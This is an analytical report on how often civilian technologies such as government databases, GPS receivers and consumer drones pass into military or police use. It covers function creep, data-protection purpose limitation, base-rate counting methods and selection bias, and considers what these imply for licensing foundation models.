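# How often civilian technologies are turned to military or police use after approval, and what that means for licensing foundation models

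## What counts as repurposing, and how its rate is counted

Repurposing is the lasting use of a technical system for a purpose other than the one for which authorities, buyers or users first accepted it. Much repurposing is harmless or welcome. Regulators worry chiefly about civilian systems that pass into military or coercive use. Coercive use is use by police, border, prison or intelligence bodies to identify, track, detain or punish people.

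Armies have taken up consumer drones, and governments have opened asylum fingerprint records to the police, but most nuclear power plants under international inspection have stayed in civilian use for decades. How often civilian technologies are repurposed now matters in practice because of foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. If a regulator licenses such a model for a stated purpose, the licence's usefulness depends on how long technologies usually keep to their stated purposes.

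The rate of repurposing is a base rate, meaning how often an event happens in a group of comparable cases, before considering the details of any one case. Statisticians call this group the reference class. A good one is hard to find here because journalists and scholars write about systems whose use changed and have little reason to write about the rest.

### Where an approved purpose is written down

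The approved purpose of a system is the use stated in the law, licence, contract, privacy notice or terms under which an authority first allowed it or a company first offered it. For a public database, that text is usually the founding statute and the regulations that list who may search the records. For exported goods, it is a licence that names a recipient and an end use. For cameras bought by a city, it is the purchase contract, for an app, the privacy notice, and for a commercial AI model, the usage policy, which contains the developer's rules on what customers may do with the model. These texts differ greatly in force, because a statute holds until a legislature amends it, while a company can usually rewrite its own terms when it likes.

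Vaguely worded approvals lower the measured rate of repurposing, even when the technology is used in the same way on the same people. If a city buys cameras "to improve public safety", police can use them for almost anything without going beyond the approved purpose, which they could not do if the city had bought the cameras "to count cars".

Repurposing has to be measured against the original terms, because a company can later revise them. Suppose a company bars military customers, drops the bar in the third year and signs a contract with an army in the fourth. The army's use complies with the terms then in force, so an observer who checks only the current terms would not count it as repurposing.

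### Repurposing and its neighbours

A technology is repurposed, in the ordinary sense, when it is put to a lasting use outside its approved purpose. For example, a city installs sensors to measure traffic, and two years later detectives search the recordings every week.

A dual-use item can serve both civilian and military ends from the start, whatever purpose its maker stated. It is repurposed only when its use changes. If a thermal camera is sold openly to both fire brigades and infantry, an army that buys one has not repurposed it. A camera sold under a contract for firefighting only has been repurposed if it is later mounted on a rifle range. An analyst who counts every dual-use item as repurposed will get a rate near 100% that reflects only the choice of items.

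Some systems are hard to classify as repurposed or not. In *Purpose and Function Creep by Design*, Wisman (2013) asked whether European Union policy on the Internet of Things, the networking of everyday objects, built in wider surveillance from the start, since connected devices let authorities exercise control from a distance. If a system was designed this way, its stated purpose was incomplete from the outset, and a short interval before police use is weak evidence that its purpose changed later.

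Misuse by one person counts as repurposing only if the institution takes up the practice. A clerk who looks up a former partner in a vehicle register, for example, breaks the system's rules but doesn't change its purpose.

A legislature can also widen a use openly by new law, as when it debates and passes an amendment that gives the police access to a database. This is public and lawful, but the new use falls outside the one first stated, and people who gave fingerprints under the old rule become subject to the new one. Such cases belong in a count of repurposing, with a separate label so that readers can exclude them. The label also matters for remedies, because an inspector can catch a police force that quietly exceeds its access but has no power over a parliament that grants wider access.

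### Creep or innovation

Scholars usually call these changes function creep, a critical term for the gradual expansion of a system beyond its original purpose. In *The concept of function creep*, the law scholar Koops (2021) observed that hundreds of publications a year use the phrase but that nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. Koops noted that authors rarely define the term, assuming readers will know what they mean. He asked why they call some expansions function creep and others innovation, when both give a system new uses.

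Koops defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing ...". "Proper activity" means what the system is supposed to do, so the definition excludes the clerk with the vehicle register. The change is transformative because it alters the kind of thing the system does, and imperceptible because it looks like a linear extension of what the system already did. In the preprint, Koops distinguishes function creep from innovation by saying that it causes concern both because of the change itself and because people have not sufficiently acknowledged it as a transformation that needs discussion. Someone who calls a change function creep is therefore claiming that others have missed a transformation, and asking for the debate that should have come before it.

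This definition describes the complaint well, but it is hard to use for counting. A sweeping statute passed after a long public fight would fall outside it or be a borderline case, while a small unannounced change could clearly qualify. Two observers may also disagree about whether the public had noticed enough, even though they agree on the day the police ran their first search. Calculating a rate requires the date of that search. Whether anyone acknowledged the change can be included in the description of how it came about.

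Arif Kornweitz, a researcher on AI and humanitarian ethics, raises a different objection to the concept of function creep. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, he argues that writers such as Koops treat it as an exception, when it is how face recognition and similar systems ordinarily work. These systems, he writes, "are built to be repurposed". He doubts Koops's remedy for the same reason. Koops would have organisations regularly assess how a system functions, discuss possible creep, and either justify a change or soften it. This works only if someone can say where the system's functions end.

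The objection is strong for general-purpose software. A model that finds tents in satellite images can help an aid agency estimate the population of a camp, and nothing in the model prevents a security service from using the same output. But Kornweitz's examples don't support a claim about how often this happens, because they don't come from a defined group of systems in which those that kept their first use could also be counted. In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, a study of Denmark's police DNA database, Bøge and Lauritsen (2017) take a less sweeping view. They argue that surveillance spreads only when people align laws, techniques and institutions for each new use, which they sometimes fail to do.

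One of Kornweitz's examples also shows a limit of counting events. The World Food Programme, the UN's food agency, keeps biometric data on aid recipients in a database called SCOPE. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analytics firm with ties to the intelligence sector, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the government would think they were supplying data to American agencies and retaliate. The agency said Palantir had no access to the SCOPE data. The data's use had not changed, so there is no event to record, even though the prospect of repurposing had put people in danger.

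### Purpose limitation and its exceptions

European data-protection law contains the best-known legal attempt to hold a system to its first purpose. Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids them to process it further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". Under this rule, which lawyers call purpose limitation, organisations may use data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original ones.

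Article 6(4) of the Regulation contains the test of compatibility. The controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data, must consider among other things:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context of collection, in particular the relationship between the person and the controller;
- the nature of the data, with special regard to sensitive categories and criminal records;
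- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

A shop that uses delivery addresses to recall a faulty heater would easily pass the test of whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose, while a clinic that wanted to give appointment records to immigration officers would struggle to meet nearly every criterion. But the organization that wants the new use is the first to judge whether it is compatible.

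A new use need not pass this test if the person consents to it. Archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics count as compatible if the controller observes certain safeguards. A Union or national law may also authorise the new use, provided the law is a necessary and proportionate measure in a democratic society to protect one of the objectives listed in Article 23 of the GDPR. That list begins with national security, defence, public security and the prevention and prosecution of crime, so this exception covers almost exactly the military and coercive uses at issue. A law that restricts people's rights on these grounds must contain specific provisions, where relevant, on matters such as the categories of data, the safeguards against abuse and the storage periods.

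Legislatures have made some repurposing of data lawful. Section 41 of Ireland's *Data Protection Act 2018* (Irish Statute Book), for example, permits processing data for a purpose other than the original one where this is necessary and proportionate to prevent a threat to national security, defence or public security, or to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute crime.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in domestic law after leaving the EU, but in 2025 Parliament reworded the principle through section 71 of the Data (Use and Access) Act and added a new Article 8A to the UK version of the Regulation. An annex to the UK version now lists reuses that the law treats as compatible, including protecting public security, detecting or preventing crime, and collecting tax. According to *What are the annex 2 compatibility conditions?*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the national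 regulator, an organisation need not assess compatibility when its reuse is necessary and proportionate for a listed purpose, but it still needs a separate lawful basis for the processing. If it first collected the data by consent, it can generally rely on the list only where it could not reasonably be expected to obtain consent again. A minister can add to the list without a new Act, through regulations that Parliament must approve.

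The EU's own text is under revision. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on a package of amendments to data, privacy and cybersecurity law. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that talks could begin once the European Parliament had settled its own position. On purpose limitation, a June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would make explicit that reuse for archiving, research or statistics needs no compatibility test under Article 6(4).

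A use can be lawful and still count as repurposing. An Irish agency that passes on records under section 41 has complied with the law, but the police use of those records still lies outside the purpose for which the agency collected them. A count limited to breaches of data-protection law would therefore miss most changes that go through a legislature. Kornweitz similarly points out that agencies with broad mandates can override purpose limitation in the name of national security. He also discusses a proposal to build the restriction into police software, so that an analysis pauses until a human has cleared a doubtful use. He worries that halting a system harms people too, such as those waiting for it to issue their documents.

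### Rules for counting

The rate of repurposing depends on the unit counted. Suppose a company sells one camera system to 40 cities for traffic management, and police in four of them gain regular access. The rate is 100% if we count products, because the only product has been repurposed, but 10% if we count deployments. A regulator who approves a product once for all buyers needs the product rate, while a council considering its own streets needs the deployment rate. Databases and funding programmes can also be units. Rates based on different units should not be averaged together.

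A technology counts as repurposed once it has a documented military or coercive use that lasts. Good evidence would be a contract, a court file, official statistics or careful reporting. A use lasts if the organization repeats it as a practice or writes it into a rule, so a trial that ends after a month does not qualify. Because some uses stay secret, the measured share of repurposed technologies is a minimum. The measured lag is the time from a system's first public operation to its first documented military or coercive use. It is longer than the true lag when documentation appears after the use begins, as it tends to.

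The lag before repurposing is counted from a technology's first public operation. If a parliament approves a database in 2010, officials open it in 2015 and detectives begin to search it in 2016, the lag is one year. Counting from approval would add five years in which there was nothing to search.

Statisticians call a system censored if it is still unchanged when observation ends. Dropping censored systems from the sample would overstate the rate of repurposing, because only systems that changed would remain, while treating them as permanently civilian would understate it, because any of them may change later. The usual remedy is to count how long each system was observed. A database that has run for two years without police access is then much weaker evidence of a low rate than one that has run for twenty. A system that closes down unchanged contributes its years up to closure.

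Three formulas then do most of the work. With *k* repurposed systems in a group of *n*:

- share repurposed = *k* / *n*
- annual hazard *h* = *k* / total system-years observed before repurposing, closure or the end of observation
- chance of repurposing within *t* years = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

The annual hazard is the chance that a system not yet repurposed changes in a given year. Take 20 imaginary databases. Four open to the police, after one, two, four and five years, which makes 12 system-years. Ten others run unchanged for eight years each and six for three years each, which adds 98. The share is 4/20, or 20%. The hazard is 4/110, about 3.6% a year, and the chance of a change within ten years comes to 31%. (Dividing events by time gives, strictly, a continuous rate, for which the matching formula is 1 − e^(−*ht*). That gives 30%, and at low hazards the difference hardly matters.)

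The share is lower than the ten-year chance because no unchanged database in the group has yet been running for ten years. The 31% assumes that the hazard stays the same from year to year, and the same data give some reason to doubt this. All four changes came in the first five years, which account for 80 system-years, so the hazard in that period was 5% a year. There were no changes in the remaining 30 system-years. If the hazard really ended after year five, the ten-year chance would be about 23%. But 30 system-years without a change are too few to establish that. By a standard rule of thumb, zero events in *m* years of observation are compatible with a hazard of up to about 3/*m*, which here is 10% a year.

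Cases of repurposing may also happen together. A war or a terrorist attack can change the use of many systems in one month, and a single statute can open every regional database in a country to police or military use. Ten databases opened by the same statute are closer to one independent observation than to ten.

### Why famous cases give no rate

If 100 of 1,000 civilian systems pass into military or coercive use, the true share is 10%. But if authors are 20 times as likely to write about a repurposed system as about an unchanged one, covering 40% of the former and 2% of the latter, the literature will contain 40 repurposed systems and 18 unchanged ones. A reader who counts them correctly will find that 69% were repurposed. Any other coverage rates with the same 20-to-1 ratio would give the same result.

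Readers cannot work out the true share of repurposed systems from the literature without knowing how selective its authors were. The same 69% would match a true share of 31% if authors were five times as likely to include a repurposed system as any other, and about 2% if they were a hundred times as likely. A list that contains only repurposed systems is even less useful, since its share is 100% whatever the true share is. Research on function creep is more prone to this problem than most, because the term is a criticism and authors use it when something has gone wrong.

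Measured lags are distorted in a similar way. For systems launched three years ago, the only changes of use observed so far are those that happened within three years. Slower changes are not yet counted, so the average lag for recent cases comes out too short.

Famous cases show how repurposing happens, who brings it about, and how quickly it can happen when conditions favour it. But a rate has to be calculated from a list compiled without regard to whether repurposing followed, such as every licence an agency issued in a year or every country that ran a certain kind of app.

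### The record for each case

Comparing cases requires the same facts about each, and the dates need the most care because one change often has several. The Danish DNA database shows the difficulty, although it is not an example of a civilian system turned coercive, since police ran it from the start. According to Bøge and Lauritsen, the Danish parliament set up the database for a short list of serious crimes, and police could not register people charged with burglary. In the autumn of 2000 the police force on the island of Bornholm found a gap in the law. It could still store unidentified DNA from any crime scene, and a new technique could extract profiles from cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles, which burglars tended to leave behind. The force could then compare a suspect's blood sample with the stored traces without registering the suspect. In early 2001 one such comparison matched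 four traces, and the burglar eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts copied the method.

| Entry | What it contains | The Danish DNA database |
|---|---|---|
| Approved purpose | The use in the first law, licence, contract, notice or terms | Investigation of listed serious crimes, such as homicide, sexual assault and arson |
| Who changed it | Buyer, operator, legislature, recipient or developer | A local police force, then other districts, then parliament |
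| Start date | First public operation | Mid-2000 |
| First documented new use | For civilian systems, the first military or coercive use | Autumn 2000, made public in early 2001 |
| Routine use or formal rule change | The date of each, where known | Burglary traces outnumbered all other profiles by 2004; parliament widened the law in 2005 |
| Existing restriction | Any legal, contractual or technical barrier to the new use | A ban on registering burglary suspects, which did not cover unidentified traces |

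The lag in this case is a few months, about four years or about five, depending on the date chosen. Most Danish police districts had already adopted the practice when the law was passed, so a study that used the statute's date would wrongly suggest that the police were slow to adopt it and had waited for parliament to act.

The same database also shows why a plan for a new use does not yet count as an event. European governments agreed in 2005 to link their police DNA databases and meant to finish by August 2011. Incompatible software, differing DNA profiles and a lack of political majorities delayed the work. Denmark's database was still not fully connected when Bøge and Lauritsen wrote in 2017.

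## Products on open sale taken up by armed forces: satellite navigation receivers and drones

Armies get most of their equipment through long contracts with defence firms, but they also buy from ordinary shops, and then nobody has to approve the change to military use. An infantry unit can order a camera drone for a few hundred dollars. By contrast, a police force that wants a city's traffic recordings needs the operator to share them, and a parliament may have to amend a statute before detectives can search a database.

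When a product is on open sale, the purpose the seller states on the box or in the terms binds almost nobody. A contract can hold a distributor to it, but not later owners. Officials inspect some licensed exports after delivery, but not goods bought in a shop. The maker also can't take a product back after the sale, just as a developer can't recall an open-weight model from people who have downloaded it.

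Whether armed forces take up a civilian product depends on its price, how easily they can get it, and whether it works well enough for the task. The last standard can be low, because a receiver that would fail an army's ten-year durability test is still useful in a six-week war.

### GPS began as a military system

The Global Positioning System (GPS) consists of at least 24 American satellites that broadcast the time and details of their orbits. A receiver that picks up four of them can work out its position in three dimensions and correct its clock. The US Department of Defense built the system for military use and still pays for most of it. The spread of GPS to drivers, farmers and phone owners therefore doesn't belong in a count of civilian technologies turned to military or police use.

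GPS satellites were dual-use from the start. The 1973 memo that set up the programme included a request that its designers consider civilian users, and the Defense Department announced a policy of civil access in 1981. According to many histories, President Reagan opened GPS to civilians in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. But Weeden (2025), a space policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government, found no directive behind the White House's announcement.

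By the mid-1980s companies were selling GPS receivers to surveyors, who could wait until enough satellites were overhead. Towards the end of the decade the American firm Magellan began selling a handheld model to boaters and hikers. Armed forces soon wanted these civilian products.

### Commercial receivers in the 1991 Gulf War

American troops who deployed to the Persian Gulf in 1990 had to cross a desert with few roads or landmarks. According to Scientific American, they had only 550 of the standard military receivers, called "manpacks", which weighed eight kilograms and cost $45,000 each. Magellan's civilian handheld cost $3,000. A GPS operations manager recalled stories of parents mailing civilian sets to soldiers. Troops fixed receivers to their vehicles with Velcro, screws or duct tape.

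Most of the buying was official. The US Air Force contracted for more than 1,000 off-the-shelf receivers in 1989, and its GPS programme office ordered more than 8,000 others from commercial suppliers after officials granted a waiver, according to the Air Force Reserve Command. The U.S. Army's *GPS Goes to War* gives about 4,000 receivers from Trimble and 1,000 from Magellan, while the National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) gives more than 10,000 bought from all makers. Some of the difference may be receivers that were bought but never reached the field. Even on the Army's lower figures, commercial receivers outnumbered manpacks by about nine to one.

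Whether this was repurposing depends on the product. Trimble's receiver, which soldiers called the "slugger", relied on the civilian signal, but the armed forces were ordering off-the-shelf receivers before the war and gave this one a military designation. That makes it close to the case of a thermal camera sold openly to both fire brigades and infantry. Magellan's handheld is a better example of repurposing, because the company had marketed it to boaters and hikers. But no known terms of sale barred soldiers from buying one, so the only approved purpose to compare its military use with is the one in its marketing.

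### Selective Availability

The US government had foreseen that enemies might use civilian receivers, so it deliberately added a random error, called Selective Availability, to the public signal. The satellites produced the error mainly by shifting the timing of their broadcasts. Radio waves travel about 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds, so a small timing error moved a civilian receiver's calculated position by tens of metres. Military sets held keys that removed the error. Civilian users could count on accuracy of roughly 100 metres, enough to find a supply depot in the desert but not to hit a particular building.

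During the Gulf War, most American receivers in the field were commercial, so the deliberate error in the civilian GPS signal degraded the navigation of the troops it was supposed to protect. The government switched the error off for the war, which gave the same accuracy to anyone else in the region with a civilian receiver.

Civilian engineers also found a way to cancel the error without keys. In differential GPS, a station at a precisely surveyed point compares its measured distance to each satellite with the true distance. If the measurement is 40 metres too long, the station broadcasts a correction of minus 40 metres, which nearby receivers can apply because the same satellite error affects them all. The US Coast Guard built a network of such stations for shipping, and the Department of Transportation planned to use satellites to send corrections to aircraft nationwide. Weeden points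 out that one federal agency was then running a programme to undo another's.

In April 1996, *GPS in Peace and War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported on a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Analysts had by then concluded that denying others the most accurate signals, as Selective Availability did, was no longer enough. President Clinton's administration had decided in March 1996 to end Selective Availability within ten years, which would give the military time to find another way of denying GPS to enemies. The Defense Department switched it off in May 2000, nearly six years early. In 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the feature.

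There seems to be no public count of the attacks that Selective Availability prevented, or of those that became possible when it ended. The effect of ending it on products is easier to trace. Weeden attributes the rapid shrinking and spread of receivers partly to this change, and also to published technical standards and the wider boom in electronics. A consumer drone needs to know its position to within a few metres to hover over one spot or fly back to its owner, and the degraded signal could not provide that accuracy without corrections.

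The American military replaced Selective Availability with local jamming, which can block the civilian signals in a combat zone while the military's own encrypted signal, M-code, keeps working. Other armed forces now jam and falsify signals too, and nearby civilians also lose them. In a 2024 report, OpsGroup, an association of people who work in international flight operations, estimated that false signals were affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly near conflicts.

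### Speed and altitude cut-offs

Makers also build speed and altitude limits into many civilian receivers, which stop giving a position above 1,000 knots (about 1,850 km/h) or 18,000 metres. The figures come from Cold War export rules, which classed a receiver that worked at higher speeds and altitudes as a munition. Makers who wanted to sell worldwide found it simplest to have the device shut off at the threshold. Some applied the two limits separately, so hobbyists' weather balloons lost their position at high altitude even though they were moving far below the speed limit. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting states, now sets its threshold for airborne receivers at 600 metres per second (2,160 km/h).

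These limits are aimed at ballistic missiles, and an ordinary receiver chip is poorly suited to one. But a government that can build such a missile can usually build or commission a receiver without the cut-off, so it is hard to say how many programmes the limits have slowed. They do not restrict the use of receivers in small quadcopters, propeller-driven attack drones or subsonic cruise missiles, which all fly well below 1,000 knots.

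Investigators who took apart Russian Orlan-10 reconnaissance drones in Ukraine found satellite navigation modules from u-blox, a Swiss company that supplies car and electronics makers. The company says that it bans the use of its products in weapons and that it stopped selling to Russia after the 2022 invasion. This is a clearer case of repurposing than the Gulf War receivers because the maker had ruled out the military use in writing.

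Restricting receivers can also hurt the civilians who depend on them. Weeden notes that American export rules limit the sale of commercial receivers that resist jamming and false signals, although the methods for making them are well known. The rules therefore make it harder for airlines and shipping companies to buy this protection.

### Galileo's restricted service

Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, dates from 1999. Its backers presented it as a civil system under civilian control, unlike GPS. They also planned an encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service, for government-authorised users such as police, border guards and emergency services. Each member state can decide whether its armed forces may use the signal.

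American officials treated Galileo's protected signal as a military matter from early on. According to Weeden, the European Union planned to place it directly over M-code, so that the United States could not jam it without also jamming its own signal. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote to several European defence ministers asking them to help change the plan. Some agreed but could do nothing, because defence ministers had no part in decisions about Galileo. The two sides settled the dispute in 2004 by agreeing to move the European signal so that it no longer lay directly over M-code.

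Galileo is hard to count as a case of repurposing because its restricted service was planned by 2001, four years before the first test satellite flew. An army that uses the service today is using the system as designed. Only the public description changed. Calling Galileo a "civil system" accurately described who would run it but gave Europeans little information about who would use it. Wisman suspects that the stated purpose of connected devices may be incomplete from the outset. That concern applies more strongly to Galileo, because the military value of its signal was the subject of a diplomatic dispute. In a count of systems that changed after they began to operate, Galileo should appear as dual-use, with no lag.

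### The first consumer drones in war

Small remote-controlled aircraft existed long before camera drones, but they took skill to fly and often needed a runway. A quadcopter has four rotors and electronics that keep it level, so a beginner can take off from a garden. One of the first mass-market models was the AR.Drone, which the French company Parrot put on sale in 2010. It had a built-in camera, and people flew it from a phone. In January 2013 the Chinese company DJI released the Phantom, which came ready to fly, used satellite positioning to hold its place and had a mount for a small camera. A version with DJI's own camera followed later that year.

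Armed groups soon began using commercial drones. Chávez and Swed (2020), in *Off the Shelf*, date the first drone use by the Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held parts of Iraq and Syria, to 2013, and name the Phantom as its preferred drone. In *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones*, they also place the general turning point around 2013, when better commercial models made drones usable by a much wider range of armed groups. There are earlier examples, such as the small Canadian surveillance drone that Libyan rebels bought in 2011. The rebels needed barely a day's training before they used it to watch enemy positions on the march to Tripoli, but it came from a specialist manufacturer and was not a mass-market product.

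The Islamic State at first used its drones to film and scout. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler 2018), a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy, dates the group's first killing with a drone to October 2016, when one carrying hidden explosives killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. By the spring of 2017 the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria. The head of US special operations forces said that "our only available response was small arms fire", even though the coalition controlled the sky above. In September 2017 observers reported only seven sightings of the group's drones. By then it had lost Mosul and most of Raqqa, its main cities, which probably explains more of the decline than any restriction on buying drones.

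A seller's intentions mattered little, because the group had so many suppliers that one shop turning away a suspicious customer would have made little difference. Rassler traced drones and parts to at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers ran companies in Britain, Spain and Bangladesh that moved money and equipment to the group, but a weapons-tracing organisation traced nine quadcopters recovered on the battlefield to sellers outside the brothers' network.

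State armies bought the same products. By August 2017, DJI made the commercial drones that US Army units used most outside formal procurement programmes. That month the Army told its units to stop using them because of worries about data security.

### Counting armed groups and attacks

Researchers have compiled several datasets on drone use by armed groups. The most detailed on attacks, *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024), lists 1,122 armed drone attacks by non-state groups between 2006 and 2023. Haugstvedt gathered them from automatic news alerts, weekly searches, the Global Terrorism Database, a conflict-mapping website and an analyst's collection of Islamic State attacks, and coded each by place, group, target and result.

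The Middle East and North Africa account for 91.3% of the attacks. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, carried out 431, and the Islamic State 257. About half of the attacks were on military targets. Roughly half of all attacks reached their target, and defenders intercepted 37%. Haugstvedt found 27 attacks in Myanmar and 22 in Mexico, but he left out many that Mexican officials had announced without a date, place or target he could check, so the true number in Mexico is higher.

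This list doesn't separate consumer drones from military ones, which is its main weakness as evidence of repurposing. Groups with ties to Iran carried out 53.9% of the attacks, or about 605, and Iran has supplied some of these groups with military models. The earliest attack listed, by Hezbollah in 2006, came years before anyone could buy a camera quadcopter. The Islamic State's 257 attacks are the largest set that clearly involved commercial and homemade drones, since the group had no state supplier.

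Chávez and Swed listed incidents from 1994 to 2019 and found 40 groups that had used drones or tried to, on every continent except Antarctica. Only three of these groups, Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, would be on the list if it covered only military-grade drones, so almost all of the spread came through civilian products.

*The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, a later study by Chávez and Swed, compares 998 armed groups active between 1995 and 2019. It comes closer to a base rate because it includes groups that never took up drones. Ties to other armed groups predicted adoption best, ahead of sponsorship by Iran. Drug-trafficking groups and groups that attacked more intensively were also more likely to adopt drones.

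If all 40 groups on the earlier list were among the 998, about 4% had adopted drones by 2019. That figure is rough because the two lists come from different searches. It also understates how attractive the technology was, because many of the 998 groups had disbanded before the Phantom went on sale. A regulator who approves products wants to know what share of products such groups adopt, which this figure does not measure.

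Later counts are much higher. *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), put the number of non-state actors known to possess drones at more than 65 in April 2024. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), a review by ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, gives 469 groups that had used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years. Growth alone can't explain the gap. ACLED counts militias, gangs and cartels, many of them small, so its list will be longer than one limited to known insurgent movements.

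ACLED describes the growth since 2020 as exponential, but its figures suggest the number of new adopters has levelled off. Of the 469 groups, 58 first used drones in an attack in 2025. If the other 411 all started in the previous four years, they averaged about 100 a year, although some probably started earlier.

The use of drones in attacks can spread very quickly within one country. The Guardian reported that ACLED counted 38 drone attacks in Colombia in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted none in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025. Both counts rose, but the ministry's total for 2025 was more than twice ACLED's. Any rate based on counts of attacks is at least that uncertain.

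### Ukraine: from shop-bought quadcopters to a drone industry

Ukrainian volunteers flew consumer drones over the front from 2014, and after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 both armies used them in large numbers. Soldiers used DJI's Mavic to scout, correct artillery fire and drop grenades.

By 2024 drones were causing 70% of battlefield deaths and injuries in Ukraine, according to the Africa Center's *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* (2025). In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put their share of battlefield strikes at 95% (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). Ukraine's armed forces count 302,000 Russian casualties from their attack drones between January and late October 2026, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this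 year* (2026). This is one side's estimate of its enemy's losses, so it is better evidence of the scale than of the exact number.

Few of these strikes still come from shop-bought drones. Workshops and factories in both countries now make drones for the war, many of them from parts that hobbyists also buy. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that Ukraine's procurement agency took delivery of almost 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025. A drone built for an army has a military purpose from the beginning. Counting every drone strike in Ukraine as repurposing would therefore mix a few years of real repurposing with the output of the arms industry that grew out of it.

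Figures on small rotor-driven drones come a little closer to measuring the use of consumer products. *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) lists 408,000 Russian drones hit in just under ten months, each recorded on video. Nearly 125,000 of these (31%) were multirotors, the family that includes quadcopters. *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the month's total equalled one drone a day for every 1.5 kilometres of front. Russian forces used these drones to find targets for other weapons, as consumer models were used at the start. But the published totals don't separate shop-bought models from those built for the army.

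### No-fly software, sales bans and export rules

Makers of consumer drones have more control after a sale than makers of receivers did, because they can update a drone's software. DJI programmed no-fly zones around airports into its drones, and added central Washington after a drone crashed on the White House lawn in January 2015. The drone compares its satellite position with a stored map and will not fly into a zone.

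According to Rassler, the coalition fighting the Islamic State tried the same method in war, with a no-fly zone for commercial drones meant to cover all of Mosul. The group's operators reportedly got around it. He was unsure how well their workaround performed, but the rate of attacks peaked during the battle for the city.

In March 2022, Ukraine's government asked DJI to block Russian forces from using its products. The company replied that it could set up a no-fly zone over the country, but that the zone would apply to every DJI drone there. Drones enforce such a zone by checking their position against a stored map, which can't identify the army flying them. A complete block would have grounded Ukraine's own scouts and rescue teams, while drones that nobody had updated would have kept flying.

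DJI suspended sales in both Russia and Ukraine that April. It said it didn't sell its products for military use and that its distributors had agreed not to supply customers who clearly planned to use them in combat. But traders elsewhere kept buying and reselling its drones. The New York Times found in Russian customs records that sellers in China had shipped more than $12 million worth of drones and parts to Russia in roughly the first year of the war, including DJI's. Ukrainian volunteers continued to buy drones in other European countries.

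Governments then restricted exports. The European Union banned the sale of even toy drones to Russia in December 2022. China, where most consumer drones come from, began requiring export licences for certain drones and parts in September 2023 and placed temporary controls on some consumer models. It also banned exporters from shipping any civilian drone that they knew was for military use. A year later it dropped the temporary controls but kept this ban. The ban applies only if the exporter knows about the military use, and an exporter who sells to a wholesaler in a third country may know very little about how the drones will be used.

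Such rules can still make drones more expensive and slower to arrive, and they gave both armies a reason to make their own. They work less well against groups that assemble drones from parts. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) found that commercial components, freely shared knowledge and improvised production had let armed groups in Myanmar adopt drones quickly. Motors and cameras have so many ordinary uses that officials can hardly license every sale. DIIS likewise concluded that global rules fail to address the security risks of civilian-grade drones.

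DJI has since replaced most of its no-fly zones with warnings, in Europe in 2024 and in the United States in January 2025, so the pilot decides whether to fly there. The company argued that regulators now had their own means of enforcing airspace rules. Its reasons had little to do with war, but the change shows that a manufacturer can remove safeguards from its software when it no longer wants them.

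### The record for both technologies

| Entry | Civilian GPS receivers | Consumer camera quadcopters |
|---|---|---|
| Approved purpose | Surveying, boating and hiking, as makers marketed them | Recreation and aerial photography; DJI later ruled out sales for combat |
| Who changed it | Buyers: the US armed forces and individual soldiers | Buyers: armed groups and volunteers, then state armies |
| Start date | Mid-1980s for surveying sets; late 1980s for Magellan's handheld | 2010 for Parrot's AR.Drone; January 2013 for DJI's Phantom |
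| First documented new use | 1989 Air Force contract; combat in 1991 | Islamic State scouting and filming from 2013; first killing in October 2016 |
| Routine use or formal rule change | 1991, with thousands of sets in the field | Spring 2017 for the Islamic State; 2022 for Russia and Ukraine |
| Existing restriction | Selective Availability; speed and altitude cut-offs | None at first; later no-fly software, sales suspensions and export rules |

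The lag for receivers is about four years counting from the surveying sets, or about two counting from Magellan's handheld. The Islamic State first used drones less than a year after the Phantom's release, and its first killing with a drone came three years and nine months after the release. Counting from the AR.Drone adds nearly two and a half years to each figure. All of these lags are short, but both products are famous because armies took them up, so they aren't representative of products in general.

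The share also depends heavily on whether we count products or individual devices. Both receivers and camera quadcopters have passed into military use, so the rate for products is 100%. Before 2022, the rate for individual devices was tiny. Haugstvedt recorded how many drones each attack involved, and his figures imply a total of at least 1,500 over 18 years, many of them military models. Makers have sold millions of consumer drones. If they had sold only one million, 1,500 would equal 0.15% of sales, although including scouting flights would raise the figure.

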